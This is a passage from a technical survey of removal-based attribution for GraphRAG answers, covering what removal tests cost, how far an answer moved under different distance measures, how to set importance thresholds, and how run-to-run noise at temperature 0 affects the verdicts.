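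The instructions can also create or hide dependence. With A removed, the Zelvorin prompt still mentions one drug and one company. A model told to use only the supplied facts should reply that it doesn't know who makes the drug, so A looks essential. With looser instructions, a model might guess that the only company in the prompt is the maker and answer "Turku" again.

Comparing the two systems' baseline answers is a simple precaution. If the controlled version gives a different answer from the deployed one, its explanation is about an answer that no user saw. Matching answers are reassuring but not conclusive, since the two systems could reach "Turku" from different material. The alternative is to run the removals on the deployed system and generate each answer several times because the results are noisier.

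### A removal that changed too much

The medical question from Balanos and colleagues shows how a careless edit can make a result hard to interpret. The two-triple path linked pulmonary hypoplasia to oligohydramnios through persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn, and the published removals compare as follows:

| What they removed | What was left of the path | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
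| Nothing | Both triples | An association |
| The node for persistent pulmonary hypertension | Two relations, each with one end missing | A sequence |
| The label "has risk factor" | The first triple, then two names with no relation between them | A sequence |
| The whole second triple | The first triple | An association |

The last two removals both delete the second fact, but only the edge removal leaves a fragment of two medical terms side by side. The fragment is therefore a more likely cause of the switch to "a sequence" than the missing fact.

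There are other possible causes. The step that turns the path into prose might render a broken path as an odd sentence or add a relation that was never in the graph. The prose also guides a search for medical articles, so an altered path could bring in different articles. The model's output could also vary at random.

A few more runs could distinguish between these explanations. The experimenter could replace "has risk factor" with a neutral but grammatical phrase, such as "appears in the same article as", and keep the retrieved articles fixed. If the model went back to "an association", the broken text would probably have caused the switch. Repeating each prompt would show how much the model's choice varies when the prompt stays the same.

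It would also help to remove the first triple, and then the whole path. The second triple is not necessary for "an association", because the model still chooses it without that triple. The first triple looks sufficient, but the model might choose "an association" with no path.

The system's explanation for users names persistent pulmonary hypertension as the most important condition for answering the question. A more technical summary for developers reports that removing this condition changed the answer twice and removing oligohydramnios changed it once. The three published removals match those counts if the system credits an edge removal to the entities at both ends. In that case, the system credited oligohydramnios with a change that happened while its name was still in the text.

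If the path really steered the model away from "a sequence", the removals would have located misleading material that a developer could correct, which would be a valuable use of the method. But the clean removal doesn't support this reading for the second triple, because the model still gave the wrong answer without that triple.

### Agents that explore the graph

In some newer systems, an agent (a language model that can call tools) retrieves information over several steps. It searches the graph, looks at an entity's neighbours, reads linked text and decides where to go next. Removing an entity can change every later step, so there is no fixed subgraph to edit. The experimenter has to alter the full graph and run the agent again from the start.

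Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, did this with 30 questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. Their graph had 1,815 entities and 1,692 relations, and the model was Mistral-Small-4-119B. They excluded five questions that the model had answered correctly without the graph, leaving 25. For each one, they recorded which entities the agent visited and which it cited, altered the graph based on those records, and ran a fresh agent on it.

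The experiment compared three agents. The main one could explore and cite freely. A "visited-only" agent had its answer rejected if it cited an entity it had not visited, and an "evidence-first" agent had to submit its evidence for checking before it could answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Change to the graph | Main agent | Evidence-first | Visited-only |
|---|---|---|---|
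| None | 76% | 80% | 72% |
| Remove cited entities | 36% | 32% | 40% |
| Remove a random set of the same size | 84% | 76% | 80% |
| Keep only cited entities | 68% | 28% | 24% |
| Keep all entities, but only the text linked to cited ones | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| Remove visited but uncited entities | 68% | 68% | 60% |

With 25 questions, each is worth four percentage points, so many of these differences are only one or two questions. The large drop after removing cited entities is more convincing. The main agent got 13 of the 19 questions it had originally answered correctly wrong, and got 3 it had originally missed right. If the removal were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time.

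The random removals make the result stronger, because they show that deleting the same amount of uncited material did not have this effect.

Even so, the main agent answered 36% of the questions correctly without the entities it had cited. The new agent may have found another route through the graph. The result therefore shows how much the whole system needed those entities, and may understate how much the original answer relied on them.

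The evidence about visited but uncited entities is much weaker. When these entities were removed, the main agent lost two correct answers and gained none, but two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance. Terrenzi and colleagues conclude that this uncited material influences the answers. The drop for all three agents supports that conclusion, but the agents share the same questions and model, so their results are not independent.

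Keeping only the cited entities affected the three agents very differently. The main agent lost five correct answers and gained three, while the evidence-first agent lost 13 and gained none. Restoring the rest of the graph, but not its text, brought the evidence-first agent from 28% back to 60% and the visited-only agent from 24% to 64%. Terrenzi and colleagues take this as evidence that agents use the graph's structure to navigate even when they can't read its text. That seems plausible, but the two agents with the largest drops were also the only two with citation checks, so part of the drop may come from the difficulty of passing those checks in a graph with only one or two entities.

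Accuracy also doesn't reflect every change in the answers. Random removal altered 30.7% of the main agent's answers even though its accuracy went up. Terrenzi and colleagues don't report repeat runs on the unaltered graph, so it is unclear how many of those answers would have changed anyway. An agent can take a slightly different route on each run and give a different answer even when nothing is removed.

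### The cost of single removal

Removing components one at a time takes one generation per component, plus one for the baseline. Li and colleagues' example about Della's gift has 21 nodes and 15 edges, so it takes 37 generations.

The computation needed for each run depends on how much of the system has to run again. Li and colleagues chose LightRAG because a single retrieval with it uses fewer than 100 tokens, compared with about 610,000 for Microsoft's GraphRAG. They estimate that 36 GraphRAG retrievals would use about 22 million tokens. That figure includes a new retrieval for every removal, but their method alters the subgraph after retrieval, so the retriever needs to run only once whichever system they use. The figure also omits the prompt tokens the model reads each time. The retriever's efficiency matters much more for tests that alter the full graph.

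Removing graph components can be cheaper than removing words, because there are usually fewer of them. Balanos and colleagues compared their method with RAG-Ex, which they set to remove five tokens at a time:

| Question set | Method | Average model calls | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Graph removal | 20 | 2,112 |
| MMLU | RAG-Ex | 65 | 4,032 |
| MedMCQA | Graph removal | 19 | 2,180.5 |
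| MedMCQA | RAG-Ex | 61 | 3,661 |

Graph removal needed 69% fewer calls on both question sets, but only 48% fewer tokens on MMLU and 40% fewer on MedMCQA. The difference in calls depends on the size of the pieces RAG-Ex removes. Removing whole sentences would take fewer calls but give less precise explanations.

For a single path of $n$ triples, testing every node, edge and triple once takes $3n + 1$ removals. The two-triple medical path needs 7. A six-triple path needs 19 removals, or 20 calls including the baseline, which is about the average that Balanos and colleagues report.

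Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues always generate answers from 20 randomly altered graphs, however many components there are. Their analyses took between 17 and 27 seconds each. Agents take more computation to test because each removal requires a complete new exploration, with a model call at every step. All of these figures are for limited sets of removals. Testing every combination of components would require far more runs than removing one at a time.

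## Measuring how far the answer moved

Each removal produces a counterfactual answer, and the importance score depends on how the experimenter compares it with the baseline. In the Zelvorin example the baseline answer is "Turku". Suppose three different removals lead to these answers:

- "It is based in Turku", which makes the same claim in more words
- "Tampere", a different city
- "The context does not say", a refusal

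A useful measure would score "It is based in Turku" near zero and the other two answers much higher, but several common measures fail to do this.

### Exact match

The simplest measure checks whether the answer is the same:

$$d(a_0, a_p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_p = a_0 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Exact string matching needs only the two answers, and it works well when the model has to pick from a list of options, as in the medical exam questions that Balanos and colleagues used. With free text, it counts "It is based in Turku" as a change from "Turku". Checking whether the new answer contains the word "Turku" fixes that case, but it also counts "It is not based in Turku" as unchanged. It would count the Swedish name "Åbo" as a change unless the experimenter supplies a list of alternative names.

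### Cosine distance between embeddings

Li and colleagues turn both answers into embeddings and define the raw importance of a component $p$ as

$$\text{Imp}(p) = 1 - \text{sim}(a_0, a_p)$$

where sim is cosine similarity. (They later rescale these scores and apply a cut-off.) This needs an embedding model but no access to the inside of the language model, and it gives a graded score. The trouble is that embeddings reflect topic and wording as well as the claim.

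Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured this with 1,000 pairs of answers per test. In one test they changed only the key fact, for example replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace as the author of *The Origin of Species*. A standard encoder gave these contradictory answers an average similarity of 0.91. In another test they paired a correct sentence, such as "The capital of France is Paris", with the name alone, "Paris", and the same encoder gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.362. Under Li and colleagues' formula, the changed fact would score 0.09 and the harmless change of form would score 0.64.

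Longer texts show the same problem. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, compared each of 8,327 passages with a near-copy containing one altered fact and with a faithful rewrite. The embedding model placed the altered copy closer to the original than the rewrite in 99.58% of cases. The rewrites averaged about five times the length of the originals, so this was a harsher test than comparing two short answers. But even in the quarter of cases where the rewrites expanded least, the altered copy was closer on average. Training the model to place faithful rewrites closer raised its success rate from 0.42% to only 29.37%.

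Negation can also have little effect on the score. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine models placed the negation closer, and the ninth gave a tie. The models did better across a larger set of sentences. Where people had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, the models placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable for judging a single removal. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) found that adding "not" to a long sentence about grant funding left the similarity at 0.98.

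These experiments did not use nomic-embed-text, the embedding model in Li and colleagues' system, so the size of the problem there may differ. That system's fixed opening sentence and temperature of 0 reduce the problem, because an unaffected answer will often match the baseline word for word and score exactly 0, so a score of 0.09 would stand out. A refusal would probably still score higher than the baseline sentence with a wrong name in it, because the refusal shares fewer words with the baseline. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on semantic similarity may bias their results.

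### Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance is the least total movement needed to turn one collection of points into another. For text, the points can be word embeddings, which gives the Word Mover's Distance that *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) describes:

$$W(a_0, a_p) = \min_{F \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\, \lVert x_i - y_j \rVert$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the embeddings of word $i$ in one answer and word $j$ in the other, and $F_{ij}$ is how much of word $i$'s weight moves to word $j$. Each answer has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its words.

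This measure can place a correct rewording farther from the original answer than a wrong answer. In an invented example, the distance is 0.4 between "Turku" and "Tampere", and 1.0 between any other two different words. Changing "Turku" to "Tampere" moves the answer 0.4. Changing it to "It is based in Turku" moves it twice as far, because each word has a weight of one fifth and the four added words contribute $4 \times 0.2 \times 1.0 = 0.8$. Dropping common words such as "it" and "is" would help, but the measure also ignores word order, so "Halvor Labs owns Halvor Foods" and "Halvor Foods owns Halvor Labs" have a distance of zero.

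Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues use a different formula:

$$W_i = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert x_j - y_j \rVert^p\right)^{1/p}$$

This pairs items by position, first with first and so on. Here $p$ is a chosen exponent, not a component. The result equals the Wasserstein distance only when no other pairing gives a smaller total. If the items are words, reordering a sentence can raise the score even though no word has changed.

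They convert the distance into a similarity, so that high values mean little change, and fit their surrogate model to it. With ordinary linear regression, all five measures they tried gave an almost perfect fit, with weighted squared errors below $10^{-30}$, so their comparison gives no real reason to prefer this measure to cosine similarity. They chose inverse Wasserstein distance because they expect it to be more sensitive to rare but influential nodes. But that argument is about the uneven structure of knowledge graphs, while the measure compares two pieces of text.

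### The probability of the original answer

Instead of generating a new answer, an experimenter can keep the baseline answer fixed and check how much less likely it becomes after a removal. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, does this with chunks of text. Applied to a graph component, the formula is

$$\text{drop}(p) = \frac{1}{|a_0|}\sum_t \Big[\log P(a_{0,t} \mid a_{0,<t}, S) - \log P(a_{0,t} \mid a_{0,<t}, S \setminus \{p\})\Big]$$

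where $a_{0,t}$ is the answer's token number $t$, $a_{0,<t}$ is everything before it and $|a_0|$ is the number of tokens. The question stays in the prompt throughout.

The drop in log-probability can detect an effect even when the answer stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers and "Turku" as a single token, that removing Triple B lowers the probability of "Turku" from 0.90 to 0.60. The model still answers "Turku", so exact match would give a change of zero, but the log-probability drops by $\ln(0.90/0.60) = 0.41$.

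The method needs token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. A separate model can supply them, as in Bouke's experiments, where none of the six scoring models had generated the answers they scored. The result then reflects how the scoring model uses the facts, which may differ from how the original model used them.

Scoring a fixed answer also ties the measurement to that answer's wording. If a removal makes the model more likely to write "It is based in Turku", the probability of starting with "Turku" falls even though the claim is the same. In a longer answer, averaging can hide a change of fact. If "Turku" is one of ten tokens and its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.02, its log-probability drops by 3.81, but the average drop is only 0.38 if the other tokens are unchanged. Bouke also warns that removing material can change the probabilities for reasons unrelated to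 the missing fact, because it shortens the prompt and shifts everything after the removed text. The signal was weakest on short-answer questions, where the scoring model could often answer from memory.

### Entailment and language-model judges

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers make the same claim if each entails the other. A natural language inference (NLI) model estimates the probability of entailment, and averaging both directions gives a distance:

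$$d(a_0, a_p) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(a_0 \Rightarrow a_p) + P(a_p \Rightarrow a_0)\big]$$

This is closer to the right question, but ordinary NLI models handle short answers badly. Hoche and colleagues paired the shortest and longest correct answers to the same question, and the average entailment probability was only 0.291. For full sentences paired with bare names, it was 0.265. A shorter answer doesn't entail the extra detail in a longer one, and a bare name such as "Turku" is a claim only when read with the question.

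An experimenter can fix this by rewriting each answer as a full statement, such as "The maker of Zelvorin is based in Turku". Hoche and colleagues instead trained an encoder that reads the question along with each answer. Its average similarity was 0.45 for pairs of answers that differed in a fact, 0.574 for a sentence paired with a bare name, and 0.801 for a short answer paired with a long one. The pairs with a changed fact scored lowest, as they should, but 0.45 and 0.574 are so close that a cut-off between them would misclassify many pairs.

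A language model can also judge whether the answer changed. To label their data, Hoche and colleagues gave a judge model the question, the model's answer and a reference answer, and asked only whether the two answers matched. In removal tests, the baseline answer replaces the reference. The judge should not assess whether either answer is true, because the baseline may be wrong, as "Gold watch" was.

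*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of whether models recognise particular people, found that embedding similarity could not replace such a judge. Replies that the judge accepted had an average similarity of 0.88 to the reference description, against 0.80 for those it rejected, but the two groups overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them. Using a judge adds a model call for each comparison. The judge also makes mistakes, so a sample of its decisions is worth checking by hand.

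The table shows the measures for the three answers from the start of this section. The embedding distances and log-probability drops are invented, and the word distances come from the invented values above.

| New answer | Exact match | Embedding distance | Word Mover's Distance | Log-probability drop for "Turku" | Entailment, given the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is based in Turku" | Changed | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.10 | Both directions |
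| "Tampere" | Changed | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.89 | Neither direction |
| "The context does not say" | Changed | 0.60 | 1.00 | 3.81 | Neither direction |

### Different answers, refusals and lost detail

A measure that ignores wording can still give the same score to outcomes that mean different things. If removing a fact makes the model refuse to answer, the model probably had no other support for an answer. If the model names another city, that city came from another source, perhaps a competing fact in the prompt or the model's memory. If "Turku, Finland" becomes "Finland", the removed fact may have supplied only the city.

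When a needed fact is missing, refusing to answer is correct and inventing an answer is a failure. This difference matters to a developer, but an importance score doesn't show which occurred. The high score for the "Della" node, for example, doesn't show that removing it led to a fabricated answer.

A simple procedure can separate the outcomes. The experimenter first checks whether the new answer is a refusal. If it isn't, entailment in each direction distinguishes the rest:

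- If each answer entails the other, the claim is the same.
- If only the baseline entails the new answer, the new answer has lost detail.
- If only the new answer entails the baseline, it has gained detail.
- If neither entails the other, the model has given a different answer.

Averaging the two directions loses this information. An embedding can't recover it either, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions. Adeola found that the model trained to detect altered facts also penalised omissions and became worse than the original at telling entailment from contradiction.

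Removing a fact might only hedge the answer, changing "Turku" to "probably Turku". *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) treats hedging, along with negation, as something text encoders need extra training to handle. A judge can record hedging as a separate outcome.

### Answers with several claims

A single score is even less informative when an answer makes several claims. Suppose the question is "What is Zelvorin for, and who makes it and where?" and the baseline answer is "Zelvorin treats asthma. Its maker is Halvor Labs, which is based in Turku." The experimenter can split this into claims $c_1, \ldots, c_m$ and calculate the share that the new answer no longer supports:

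$$d(a_0, a_p) = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_p \Rightarrow c_i]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the new answer entails the claim and 0 if it doesn't. For an invented model that uses only the facts in its prompt, the results are:

| Triple removed | Treats asthma | Made by Halvor Labs | Maker based in Turku | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (made by) | Kept | Lost | Lost | 2/3 |
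| B (based in) | Kept | Kept | Kept | 0 |
| C (head office in) | Kept | Kept | Kept | 0 |
| D (treats) | Lost | Kept | Kept | 1/3 |

The columns are more useful than the total because they show that D matters only to the claim about asthma, and A only to the claims about the maker. Each lost claim can also be labeled by whether the new answer contradicts it, declines to answer or leaves it out. Checking the new answer's claims against the original answer finds claims that the model has added.

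Bouke's results give some support for scoring smaller units. On all three test sets, scoring each sentence separately identified unsupported sentences better than applying one score to the whole answer, improving AUC by 0.033 to 0.071. When an answer is split into claims, each claim has to make sense alone, so "which is based in Turku" must become "The maker of Zelvorin is based in Turku". The experimenter should split the baseline answer once and reuse the same list of claims, since a fresh split for each removal could change the scores.

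### An example from financial auditing

In *Towards Explainable Multi-Agent Systems with GraphRAG*, presented at a 2025 workshop, Slany, Amling and colleagues (2026) used cosine distance to compare long answers. In their system for financial audits, several software agents store their results in a knowledge graph, and a language model writes an answer from the agents' subgraphs. To find how much each agent contributed, the researchers removed its whole subgraph and generated the answer again.

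A request to summarise Ina Marie's publications on financial audits illustrates the method. The three subgraphs contain the researcher's name, the title of a paper and the subject area.

| Subgraph removed | Score | What happened to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.0482 | It described the paper but no longer named Ina Marie |
| Publication | 0.3984 | It named Ina Marie but gave only a vague account of the research |
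| Subject area | 0.2288 | It named Ina Marie and the topic but left out the paper's title |

Slany and colleagues conclude that the publication matters most, which is reasonable for a request about publications. The low score for the researcher is harder to accept, because the answer generated without the researcher no longer linked the paper to the person in the question. Both that answer and the baseline contain the paper's full 11-word title, which probably kept their embeddings close. The score for the subject area is also hard to interpret. Removing the subject area made the title disappear from the answer, although the title was still in the prompt. This could be random variation, which a single run can't rule out.

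The larger test used the 100 companies with the highest relative stock returns in 2016. For each company, one subgraph explained a prediction of the company's return and another explained a prediction for its sector. GPT-4o-mini compared the two explanations in three tasks, worded neutrally or with a focus on one of them, and interpreted a single explanation in two more. Removing a subgraph produced a higher score when the subgraph was relevant to the task. But the sector subgraph generally scored lower than the company one, so the scores only partly followed the focus of the instructions.

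The score for removing both subgraphs also did not equal the sum of the scores for removing each one. This may mean that the subgraphs interact, but the measure alone could produce the same result. Suppose removing either of two facts makes the model refuse in the same words, with a score of 0.6. Removing both would then produce the same refusal and a score of 0.6, not 1.2. Cosine distance also has a maximum, so the scores for large changes can't keep adding up. Slany and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and list the lack of a comparison with other methods as a limitation.

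### Matching the measure to the answer

For multiple-choice questions, the chosen option is the best starting point, because wording can't affect it. If the model's probabilities are available, a drop in the original option's probability also shows changes too small to switch the choice. An unchanged option doesn't rule out that the model lost a crucial fact. If it has to choose from four options and guesses at random, it will still pick the original one 25% of the time.

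For short answers such as names and dates, a match that allows alternative names will settle most cases, and a judge that is given the question can decide the rest. Refusals need their own category. Embedding distance is a poor measure here because a bare name and a full sentence giving the same answer can be far apart, while two different names can be close together.

Long answers need to be compared claim by claim, using a judge or an NLI model. Doing this for dozens of removals takes a lot of compute, but it is unnecessary when an answer matches the baseline word for word. High embedding similarity is not enough to justify skipping the comparison, because changing one name or adding a "not" may barely lower the similarity.

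## Turning scores into a verdict of importance

Each removal gives a score, but someone reading an explanation usually wants a list of the facts that mattered. That list consists of the components that score above an importance threshold.

### Dividing by the largest score

Li and colleagues rescale the scores before applying a threshold. They divide each component's raw score by the largest score for the same question:

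$$\text{Imp}_{\text{norm}}(p) = \frac{\text{Imp}(p)}{\max_{p' \in P} \text{Imp}(p')}$$

Here $P$ is the set of components they removed. A component is important if its normalised score is above 0.5, which means that removing it moves the answer more than half as far as the most influential removal does. Two invented questions with three components each show how the rule behaves:

| | Raw scores | Normalised scores | Important |
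|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 1.00, 0.67, 0.33 | First and second |
| Question 2 | 0.80, 0.30, 0.02 | 1.00, 0.375, 0.025 | First only |

In Question 1, two components pass even though none of the removals changed the answer much and a slight rewording could explain all three scores. In Question 2, the second component has a large effect but fails because the first has a larger one. It would have passed if the experimenter had not tested the first.

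The top component always gets a normalised score of 1, so the rule labels at least one component important whenever any raw score is above zero, and it can't show that the answer depended on none of the retrieved facts. (If every score is zero, the formula divides by zero and the experimenter has to handle the case separately.) The verdicts also can't be compared between questions, since a raw score of 0.02 passes in Question 1 and 0.30 fails in Question 2. Rescaling nodes and edges separately causes the same problem, because the top edge gets a 1 even if removing any edge had little effect.

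Relative scores are still useful. Dividing by a constant keeps the order, so they rank the evidence behind a single answer, which is all a user needs to decide which facts to check first. They also adjust for anything that raises or lowers every score for a question. For example, losing one key fact may move the embedding of a long answer much less than that of a short one, which a fixed cut-off on raw scores would ignore. However, a high rank does not prove that a fact has a large effect on the answer.

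### Other ways to draw the line

Several simple rules give different verdicts on the same two questions:

| Rule | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the largest score | First and second | First only |
| Any change | All three | All three |
| Top two | First and second | First and second |
| At least an equal share of the total | First and second | First only |
| Raw score above 0.10 | None | First and second |

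Balanos and colleagues treat any change in the answer as a sign that the removed element matters, which suits multiple-choice questions better than free text. To show users the most influential element, they count how many removals of different types changed the answer for each one. In their medical example, the count was two for persistent pulmonary hypertension and one for oligohydramnios. But all three published removals involved the first condition and only two involved the second, so the rates are two in three and one in two, a much smaller difference. An entity in the middle of a path is usually involved in more removals than one at the end, and dividing each count by the number of removals attempted for that entity would correct for this.

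A top-$k$ rule returns the $k$ highest-scoring components, however small their scores. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested such selections on cybersecurity questions with six text segments each. One test kept only the top segments, and another removed only those segments. With Qwen3-32B and a scoring method called TracLLM, the top three segments alone recovered all the accuracy that the full context had added. Removing those three lost only 44% of that gain, so the other three could partly replace them.

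Trinh and colleagues also use an equal-share rule, but to guess whether a segment's influence came from the prompt or from the model's training. With $n$ components, a component passes if its share of the total positive score is at least $1/n$. If no score is negative, this means scoring at least the average, so at least one component always passes here too. Irrelevant components also lower the threshold. The average in Question 2 is 0.37, so the component that scored 0.30 fails. If the retriever had returned another 33 components that all scored zero, the average would fall to 0.03 and the same component would pass.

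An absolute cut-off on raw scores has the advantage that it can return an empty list. But it needs a measure whose values mean the same thing for every question. Embedding distance does not meet this requirement, because a harmless change in an answer's form can score higher than a changed fact.

The experimenter can also choose the cut-off using questions where the right verdict is known. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, did something similar with prompts about heart disease. They made control changes that should not affect the recommendation, such as a different patient name, and target changes that should, such as a cholesterol level that puts the patient in another risk group. They measured how often their test detected each kind. Phi-3 was the best model when they allowed 1% false alarms, and Mistral-7B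 was the best at 5%.

For GraphRAG, the labelled questions could be about invented entities such as Zelvorin, so that the model can't answer from memory and the experimenter knows which triples it needs. If a question depends on who makes Zelvorin, removing "made by" would be a target change and removing "treats asthma" would be a control. The experimenter would then pick a cut-off that flags at most, say, 5% of the controls. The cut-off may not carry over to a different model, measure or type of question.

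### How much answers vary at temperature 0

Of these rules, only the calibrated one allows for answers that change even when the input doesn't. Setting the temperature to 0 should prevent such changes, but in practice it often doesn't.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which a Qwen3 model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

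The cause is rounding. A server processes requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because the hardware rounds after each addition, a different order can slightly change the total, and that can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When Thinking Machines fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and type of processors also affect the output, and that the effect is largest in reasoning models, where an early difference can change the rest of the chain of thought.

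Many current commercial models don't offer temperature 0. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested seven models, each through two services. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected the setting. The Gemini models accepted it but ignore it, according to Google's documentation. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes a similar statement from DeepSeek that the setting causes no error and has no effect in its reasoning model. An experimenter could easily believe that a test ran at temperature 0 when it did not.

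Suzuki's task resembles a removal test with a multiple-choice answer. A model read documents about a medical device and judged whether they met a requirement, choosing from "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" and "Cannot determine". Each of the 14 combinations of model and service received the same 70 prompts five times a day for two days. The answer to at least one prompt changed in 12 of the 14 combinations.

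GPT-6 Luna, accessed through Microsoft's Azure, varied most. Two runs of the same prompt on the same day gave different labels 13.7% of the time on average. At that rate, an experimenter who tested 36 removals and counted any change of label would find about five that looked important even if none had any effect.

However, the variation was concentrated in 18 of the 70 prompts, where about half of all pairs of runs disagreed. On the other 52, the label was the same in all five runs. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of language skills, reports a similar pattern at temperature 0, with the remaining variation limited to items where two options are nearly tied. Noise therefore has to be measured separately for each question, because an average would be too high for most questions and far too low for the rest.

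Agreement among a few runs is weak evidence of stability. If the answer changes with probability $r$ on each run, the chance of no change in five runs is $(1-r)^5$, which is still 5% when $r$ is 0.45. As Suzuki points out, five identical runs therefore rule out only rates above 45%.

Longer answers tend to vary more. Through Anthropic's own service, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 of 70 prompts, the passages it cited as evidence on 23, and its full output on all 70. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) explains that a longer answer has more tokens at which two runs can diverge. Often only the wording differs. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote six different versions of a program in 50 runs at temperature 0, and all six preserved the content the study was checking.

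Small models run on a local computer, like those Li and colleagues used, are probably steadier. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, ran two models at temperature 0, repeating each prompt 20 or 30 times, and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. A perfectly stable model would score 0.03 to 0.05.

| Model | Same prompt | Prompt reworded with the same meaning |
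|---|---|---|
| llama3.1-8b | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.24 | 0.57 |

Harmless rewording produced two to three times as many distinct answers as exact repetition. Removing an irrelevant triple also alters the prompt without changing anything the answer depends on, so repeating the baseline alone will underestimate the noise in a removal test. A server with fixed-order arithmetic guarantees that the removal caused any difference between the answers with and without the triple, but that difference may still not be meaningful.

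### Setting the threshold from the noise

The noise floor is the amount by which answers differ when nothing relevant has changed. An experimenter can estimate it for one question and use it as the importance threshold:

1. Generate the baseline answer several times from the unaltered prompt and measure how far the answers are from each other. This gives the variation between identical runs.
2. Remove random components that the answer should not need, matching the size of the real removals, and measure each change.
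3. Take a high percentile of those changes, such as the 95th, as the noise floor. If the repeats in step 1 vary more than that, use the higher figure.
4. Remove each component of interest and compare its score with the floor.
5. Repeat any removal that scores near the floor, and compare its average with averages of the same number of noise runs.

Suppose random removals in both invented questions change the answer by at most 0.04. All three components in Question 1 then fail. In Question 2, the components with 0.80 and 0.30 pass and the one with 0.02 fails. These verdicts fit the raw scores, whereas the half-of-the-largest rule gets both questions wrong.

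Step 2 is the hard one because the experimenter doesn't yet know which components are irrelevant. If some of the random removals take out a needed fact, the floor will be too high and real effects will fall below it. In Terrenzi and colleagues' control, for instance, random removals changed 31% to 53% of answers, depending on the system.

One solution is to add decoys, which are triples from an unrelated question, to the subgraph before generating the baseline. Removing a decoy can't take away a needed fact, so any change it causes is noise. Decoys can also match the size of a real removal. For example, removing a node with three edges can be compared with removing an unrelated entity that also has three. Decoys make the prompt longer, so the experimenter should check that adding them doesn't change the original answer.

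The number of noise removals limits how strict the threshold can be. If a component has no real effect, its score is equally likely to take any place among the $m$ noise scores, so the chance that it beats them all is

$$\frac{1}{m+1}$$

A false-alarm rate of 5% therefore takes at least 19 noise removals.

Rauba and colleagues offer a more formal test for models whose answers vary between runs. They generate several answers from the original prompt and equally many from the altered one. They then calculate how similar the original answers are to each other and how similar they are to the new ones, and measure the difference between these two sets of similarities. To see whether chance could explain that difference, they shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and repeat the calculation. The p-value is

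$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}$$

where $B$ is the number of shuffles and $c$ is the number that gave a difference at least as large as the real one. The shuffling reuses existing answers, so it needs no extra model calls.

Their results also show what happens when a rule ignores noise. They told GPT-4 to answer a medical question in each of eight roles. Only "comedian" and a reviewer for an AI conference had statistically significant effects, with effect sizes of 0.32 and 0.28. The four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, had effect sizes of 0.20 to 0.25, none of them significant. Li and colleagues' rule would count any role above 0.16, half the maximum, as important, which is seven of the eight. Roles aren't graph components and the scale is different, but the example shows that noise alone can produce scores well above half the maximum.

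If a model's answers hardly vary between runs, even a trivial but consistent change of wording will be significant under the shuffling test. Decoys address that problem, so it makes sense to use both.

### Testing many components at once

For the question about Della's gift, a full set of single removals tests 36 components. If none of them mattered and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the expected number of false alarms would be $36 \times 0.05 = 1.8$. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be

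$$1 - 0.95^{36} \approx 0.84$$

An explanation that lists two important facts could therefore consist entirely of noise.

The Bonferroni correction, which Rauba and colleagues suggest as a default, divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. With 36 tests, each component needs a p-value of at most $0.05/36 \approx 0.0014$. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent, as when a node and one of its edges share a triple.

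The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve and removing a needed fact raises the score by three standard errors (a standard error is the typical random error in the score). A one-sided test at 5% would detect that fact 91% of the time, but the corrected test only 50% of the time. Getting back to 91% would take about 2.1 times as many repeats, because random error shrinks only with the square root of their number.

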